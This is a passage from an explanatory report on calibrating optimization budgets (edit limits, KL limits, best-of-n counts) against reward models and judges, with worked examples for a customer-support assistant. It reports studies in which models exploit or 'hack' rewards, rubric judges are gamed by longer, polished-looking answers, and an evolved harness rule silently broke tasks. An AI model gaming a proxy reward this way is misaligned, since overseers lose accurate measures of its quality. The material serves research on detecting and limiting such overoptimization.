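Limits on each step can add up to a large total. Xu's five limits together allow 1,500 added lines, about 30 times the length of the starting program. Exceptions allow further growth. In the fifth round, an update by GLM-5.3-Flash failed. A repair added 68 lines under a separate limit and the repeated update added 96, so the harness grew by 164 lines in a round with a nominal limit of 100.

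The counting argument also requires a limit on the total number of edits. If the company allows five edits per round for 20 rounds, the final prompt can differ from the original by 100 edits. With 2,000 tasks, the bound is then 55 points instead of 13.

A cumulative limit compares each new version with the original baseline rather than with the previous version. This is better than adding up the sizes of the edits, because adding a paragraph and later removing it leaves the prompt unchanged. A limit per step still makes each change easier to review and to link to a change in the score. To continue past the cumulative limit, the company's employees can grade the current version and make it the new baseline if it is better than the old one. Replacing the baseline automatically after each accepted edit would turn the cumulative limit into a limit per step.

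Scores can drift in the same way. In their coding experiments, Xia and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of the same harness could differ by 1.7 points. If each new version only had to score within 1.7 points of the previous one, the score could fall by 34 points over 20 rounds. They therefore require each version to be within 1.7 points of the best score so far.

### Checking behavior on fixed inputs

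A one-line edit can greatly improve or harm an agent's behavior because the agent may read or run that line in every task. In Xu's study, the starting harness often failed on a web research benchmark because search results exceeded the model's input limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness cut off overly long results, and the score rose from 34 to 90.

In a later round, the same model added 42 of the 100 lines it was allowed. One of the new rules ended a task as soon as the agent sent the user a message. On GAIA2, a benchmark with simulated phone apps, some tasks require the agent to keep working after its first message. The agent solved 8 of 20 held-out tasks of this type before the update and none afterward.

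Xu had tried to prevent such regressions by rerunning 20 previously solved tasks before the update and showing the model the results. Four of these tasks came from GAIA2 but covered only three of its five task types. The agent solved 38 held-out tasks of those three types both before and after the update, while the number it solved of the other two types fell from nine to zero. A set of fixed test inputs therefore has to cover every important type of task, and the company has to run it both before and after the edit.

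The support company can combine an edit limit with such a check as follows:

1. **Fix the baseline.** Save the current prompt, code, model version and settings. Set a limit on the total number of lines added and deleted relative to this version, and a smaller limit for each step.
2. **Read each change before testing it.** Xia and colleagues use a language model to reject edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. An employee can do the same for short edits, and also look for deleted safeguards and new permissions.
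3. **Choose probe inputs.** Collect, for example, 20 customer requests from each of ten categories, including rare requests where a mistake would be expensive. The optimizer must not see them. They don't need correct answers, because their purpose is to detect changes.
4. **Measure normal variation.** Run the baseline several times on each probe and record its decisions, such as whether it promises a refund, which tools it uses and whether it transfers the customer to an employee. The wording of an answer can vary without any change in these decisions.
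5. **Compare the edited version with the original baseline.** Count the changed decisions in each category separately. If a count is higher than normal variation would explain, employees read the changed answers and decide whether to accept the edit.

Suppose two runs of the baseline make different decisions on 6 percent of the probes. If an edit has no effect, a category of 20 probes will show five or more differences only 0.6 percent of the time, and at least one of the ten categories will show that many about 6 percent of the time. An edit that changes half the decisions in a category would produce five or more differences there 99 percent of the time. Five is therefore a reasonable threshold for a review.

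The check is much weaker for changes that affect few requests. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request, the company needs about 3/s probes, where s is the share of requests affected. That means 30 probes for a change affecting 10 percent of a category, and 300 for one affecting 1 percent. For rare but costly cases, such as a refund request one day after the deadline, writing specific probes is more efficient.

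If the company can obtain output probabilities, it can also use the probes to estimate the KL divergence between the assistant's outputs under the new prompt and under the old one. It can then apply a limit in nats to each category, alongside the edit limit.

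## Reusing a budget on another task, proxy, model or search method

Every limit discussed so far comes from measurements on one combination of assistant, judge, task and search method. Companies replace these parts often, and few can afford a full round of expert grading after each change. Whether an old limit still works depends on which part has changed.

### A larger or different model

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger model gained less because it started with better answers. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Results were similar with a much larger reward model. A limit in nats would therefore have carried over from one model to the other better than a limit in training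 steps, because the larger model moved fewer nats in the same number of steps.

Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and acknowledge that they may have missed a trend. Later work has sometimes relied on the finding without testing it. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to justify its choice of model.

Studies that varied model size found conflicting patterns. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models directly on preference pairs, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than larger models with the same penalty, and it began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. In the maximum-entropy experiments mentioned earlier, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse than both the smaller and the larger model at similar KL levels.

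Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite order. They trained four sizes of the open Qwen3 model to write stories, with another language model as the judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked in quality near the end of a run of about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. The peaks are measured in steps, so they don't show whether a limit in nats would have carried over between model sizes.

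Other studies measured how much models exploit a reward, which is related to the peak budget but doesn't determine it:

- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less, but a 32-billion model still did so at a rate of 11.9 percent in the best setting.
- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the reverse for one environment. Exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, and its measured rate rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion.
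- Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same growth in exploitation at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Switching to a model from another developer can matter more than a change in size. Gui and colleagues used the reward model Eurus-7B to choose among programs written by different language models. The one-eighth of programs with the highest Eurus scores were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. Using 32 candidates instead of the best number lowered accuracy by 1 point with Llama's programs and 18 points with Claude's. The task and the reward model were the same in both cases.

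### A new judge

Gao and colleagues varied their reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the peak in true reward moved with model size. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient α in their fitted curve hardly changed, while β, which produces the decline, fell steadily as the reward model grew. If the peak is at 4 nats and a larger reward model lowers β by 10 percent with α unchanged, the peak moves to 5.8 nats. More training data also reduced overoptimization.

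Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimization, however they reached that error. The support company therefore has little basis for setting a new judge's budget from its accuracy.

The story-writing experiments count against it. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories, but the immediate judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched settings. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the immediate judge's writer reached a peak rating of 961 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. The reasoning judge's writer peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a writer trained by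 a reasoning judge with no special training was at 542. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold evaluator was another language model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of story pairs.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that the peak can move when the judge changes. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of criteria, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of its run. A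 limit of 200 steps would have suited the first run but stopped the second too early, and a limit set using the stronger judge would have let the first run continue past its peak.

The researchers also measured how often the whole panel rejected a criterion that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. This rate rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one.

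But a stronger judge doesn't automatically justify a larger budget. Models that graded without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. If the support company's grading instructions leave out something customers care about, a judge that follows them more faithfully won't fix the problem.

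How far a model must move from the reference to achieve a given improvement also depends on the reward model. In experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a model trained with a perfectly accurate reward model reached a given true reward at a much smaller KL divergence than one trained with a less accurate reward model. The same KL limit therefore allows less improvement when the reward model is less accurate.

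### From selection to training

A KL limit set for one search method transfers poorly to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and also reached a far higher KL before the score began to fall. Training can increase KL by changing the model in ways unrelated to the score.

A limit transferred between best-of-n and training can be too strict or too loose, depending on the direction. If the support company's best-of-n calibration gives 16 candidates, or 1.84 nats, a training run with that limit would probably stop well before its peak. A training limit of 10 nats, applied to best-of-n, would allow the 60,000 candidates calculated earlier, which is likely far too many.

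The proxy score is a better common measure. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score later peaked higher. So if answers were best when the judge's average grade was 0.80 under best-of-n, the company could pause training at 0.80 and have its employees grade a sample. That threshold is only a first guess, and a KL penalty makes it less reliable, since penalized models had higher proxy scores for the same gold score.

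*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses another unit to measure what training adds to an image model, the number of samples from the original model. If one image from the trained model is as good as the best of eight from the original, training was worth eight samples. The study uses one model to pick images and another to judge them, and also collects human labels. A measure like this compares what two methods achieve, but it doesn't show where either begins to do harm.

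Direct preference training has no separate reward model, so there is no ordinary proxy score to convert. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can still overoptimize. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalize a model for ranking a pair wrongly. With all three, summaries improved and then got worse as the KL divergence from the reference grew. When the KL penalty was weak, most models peaked after a quarter of the training data. The same KL penalty weight produced different divergences across the methods, with IPO generally staying closer to the reference and overoptimizing less. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted summary quality, so a company using these methods has to evaluate the outputs directly.

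### Another kind of task

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and code generation. In six of the 65 pairings, all on code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. The same reward models did not have this problem on the other four tasks.

| Reward model | Program pairs ordered correctly | Best number of candidates | Loss at 32 candidates (points) |
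|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

The losses for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 are less certain than the others. Nemotron did worse with 32 candidates than with one, even though it has 340 billion parameters.

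The wrong programs ranked highest were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and come with an explanation, but less likely to contain examples or tests. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with a judge that rewards code for looking good. A company that calibrated on mathematics and then reused a limit of 32 candidates for code could lose up to 17 points. All six pairings were also harmful or harmless depending on which language model had written the programs. Gui and colleagues conclude that no single budget was safe for every task in their data.

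The support company has reason to calibrate refund disputes separately from routine billing questions, even though one benchmark doesn't show that code is always riskier. Harness searches also differ between tasks. In the VeRO experiments, more evaluations helped with customer service but not with science questions.

### The same answers in a different format

The judge's input format can change the best number of candidates even if the judge, the task and the answers stay the same. Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several formats. In the normal format, the model received the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply, and the best number of candidates was 64. When it received only the answer, the best number fell to 4.

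The obvious explanation is that a judge can't grade an answer without the question, but the experiment also changed the answer's role. Chat models receive text with markers that show who wrote it, and the answer-only format marked the answer as a message from the user. Tulu was therefore scoring answers in a role they don't normally have.

To separate the two explanations, Gui and colleagues kept the normal roles but replaced the question with either a note that it was missing or a question from another problem.

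| What the reward model saw | Pairs ordered correctly | Best n | Fall from best n to 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only, as a user's message | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Note in place of the question | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

Only the answer-only format produced a clear fall, so the missing question can't fully explain it. The change of role probably contributed, but no condition changed the role while keeping the question. The peak of 64 in the normal format is also imprecise.

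The effect also depended on the reward model and the problems. With a second reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, results were still improving at 256 candidates when the model was given only the answers. On easier, grade-school problems, results didn't clearly fall with either format for any of the four reward models tested. The support company has reason to check its limit after even a small change to how its software formats conversations for the judge.

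### Robot control

In the robotics study mentioned earlier, published in November 2026, Khattar and colleagues found similar problems outside text generation. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements controlled a simulated robot arm. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, weighting safety and progress on the task equally, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

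The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each. They then introduced three kinds of error into the simulator used to choose actions, but left the simulated world in which the robot moved unchanged. One error added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. "Safe completion" in the table means the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

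| Tasks | Error in the simulator | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Average of the three | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Working near people, hardest level | Too strong a response | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
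| Placing a banana | Too weak a response | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, more candidates still helped a little, even with a faulty simulator. The researchers selected the groups with large declines after seeing the results, and the two single tasks had only ten runs per setting, so these examples show that declines can happen but not how often. The decline near people persisted when the researchers increased the number of runs per task from 10 to 18. However, the predicted score also fell in that group, so a task that involved placing a frying pan is a clearer example of quality falling while the proxy score rises. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

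With position noise, a safety filter that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. The search still chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75. More candidates gave it more chances to find an action that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

The study also tested whether a calibration carries over to other tasks. For the errors in the arm's response, the researchers used three tasks to choose new weights for safety and progress, then applied them to the other 57. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3 to 53.9 percent. But when it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2 to 48.8 percent and violations rose from 3.2 to 5.1 percent. The new weights also changed how strongly selection favored the highest score, which may explain part of the difference.

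### Deciding what to recalibrate

An employee's grade for an answer doesn't depend on the judge. If the support company changes only its judge, it can have the new judge score the old answers and recalculate the whole curve from the existing grades. If it changes the assistant or the task, employees have to grade new answers, which makes recalibration much more work.

| What changed | Are the old grades usable? | What to do |
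|---|---|---|
| Judge model, its instructions or its input format | Yes | Full recalibration on the old answers |
| Small change to the assistant's prompt, or a new size of the same model | No | Small check of the old limit |
| Assistant model from another family | No | Full recalibration on new answers |
| New type of task | No | Full recalibration for that type |
| Best-of-n replaced by training, or one training method by another | No | New performance curve |

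The evidence that a small check is enough after a change of model size is the weakest in the table, because the studies disagree. A company that can afford more grading should do more.

To run a small check on a limit of 16 candidates, the company draws 16 answers to each of 200 questions. Employees grade the first answer, the winner among the first four and the winner among all 16. These are sometimes the same answer, so the check takes about 500 grades, compared with 6,400 for a full pool of 32 answers per question. If only one of the two winners is good on a quarter of the questions, the check has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a nine-point fall between four and 16 candidates. It would usually catch losses as large as the worst ones in code generation, but would often miss a loss of four or five points. If 16 candidates do worse than four, the company lowers the limit and recalibrates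 fully.

#### A starting limit without new grades

Suppose the company replaces its judge with a newer model. The old limit was 16 candidates, and employees had graded mainly the answers that the old judge ranked in its upper half. Some of the new judge's favorites therefore have no grade yet. Until employees have filled these gaps, the company can use the lowest of three numbers:

1. **The old limit**, 16. Nothing yet justifies going higher.
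2. **The point at which the old judge starts to disagree.** The new judge picks the best of n for each n up to 32, and the old judge grades the winners. If the old judge's average grade rises until n = 6 and then falls, the limit is 6.
3. **A limit for the worst known failure.** Best-of-n can make a failure at most n times as likely. If at most 0.5 percent of ordinary answers promise a refund wrongly, and the company will accept 2 percent, the limit is 4.

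The company starts with four candidates. The second number is useful only for flaws that the two judges don't share. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made very similar kinds of mistakes, even though the weak one made about seven times as many. Starting with one or two candidates is safer for a new type of task with no known failure rate. With two candidates, even a judge that ranks answers exactly backwards can lower the share of good answers by at most 25 percentage points, compared with 78 with 16 candidates.

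In a training run with a rubric, the model's probabilities can provide another warning. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. That is a wide margin when the peak comes at step 200. The measure requires no grades, but it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

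#### Recalibrating for the new judge

Employees now grade the missing answers in the upper half of the new judge's ranking, plus a few from the lower half. The company must leave out any answers that it used to train the new judge, which would make the judge look better than it is. It then calculates the share of good answers for each number of candidates. The results might look like this:

| Candidates (n) | Old judge | New judge |
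|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 63% |
| 8 | 67% | 58% |
| 16 | 69% | 47% |
| 32 | 66% | 35% |

The values in the first row must match because, with only one candidate, the judge has no choice to make. In this example, the new judge orders 66 percent of pairs correctly and the old one 63 percent, so a standard accuracy test would favor the new judge. But the new judge overrates a certain kind of bad answer, so only about a quarter of the answers in the top five percent of its ranking are good. With the new judge and the old limit of 16, the assistant would give fewer good answers than with no selection.

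The company sets the new limit at four and confirms it with the split-sample test described earlier. It should also reconsider replacing the judge, because at most 63 percent of answers are good with the new judge, compared with 69 percent with the old one and 16 candidates. The switch makes sense only if generating a quarter as many answers saves enough to justify the lower share of good answers, or if the company can correct the flaw first.
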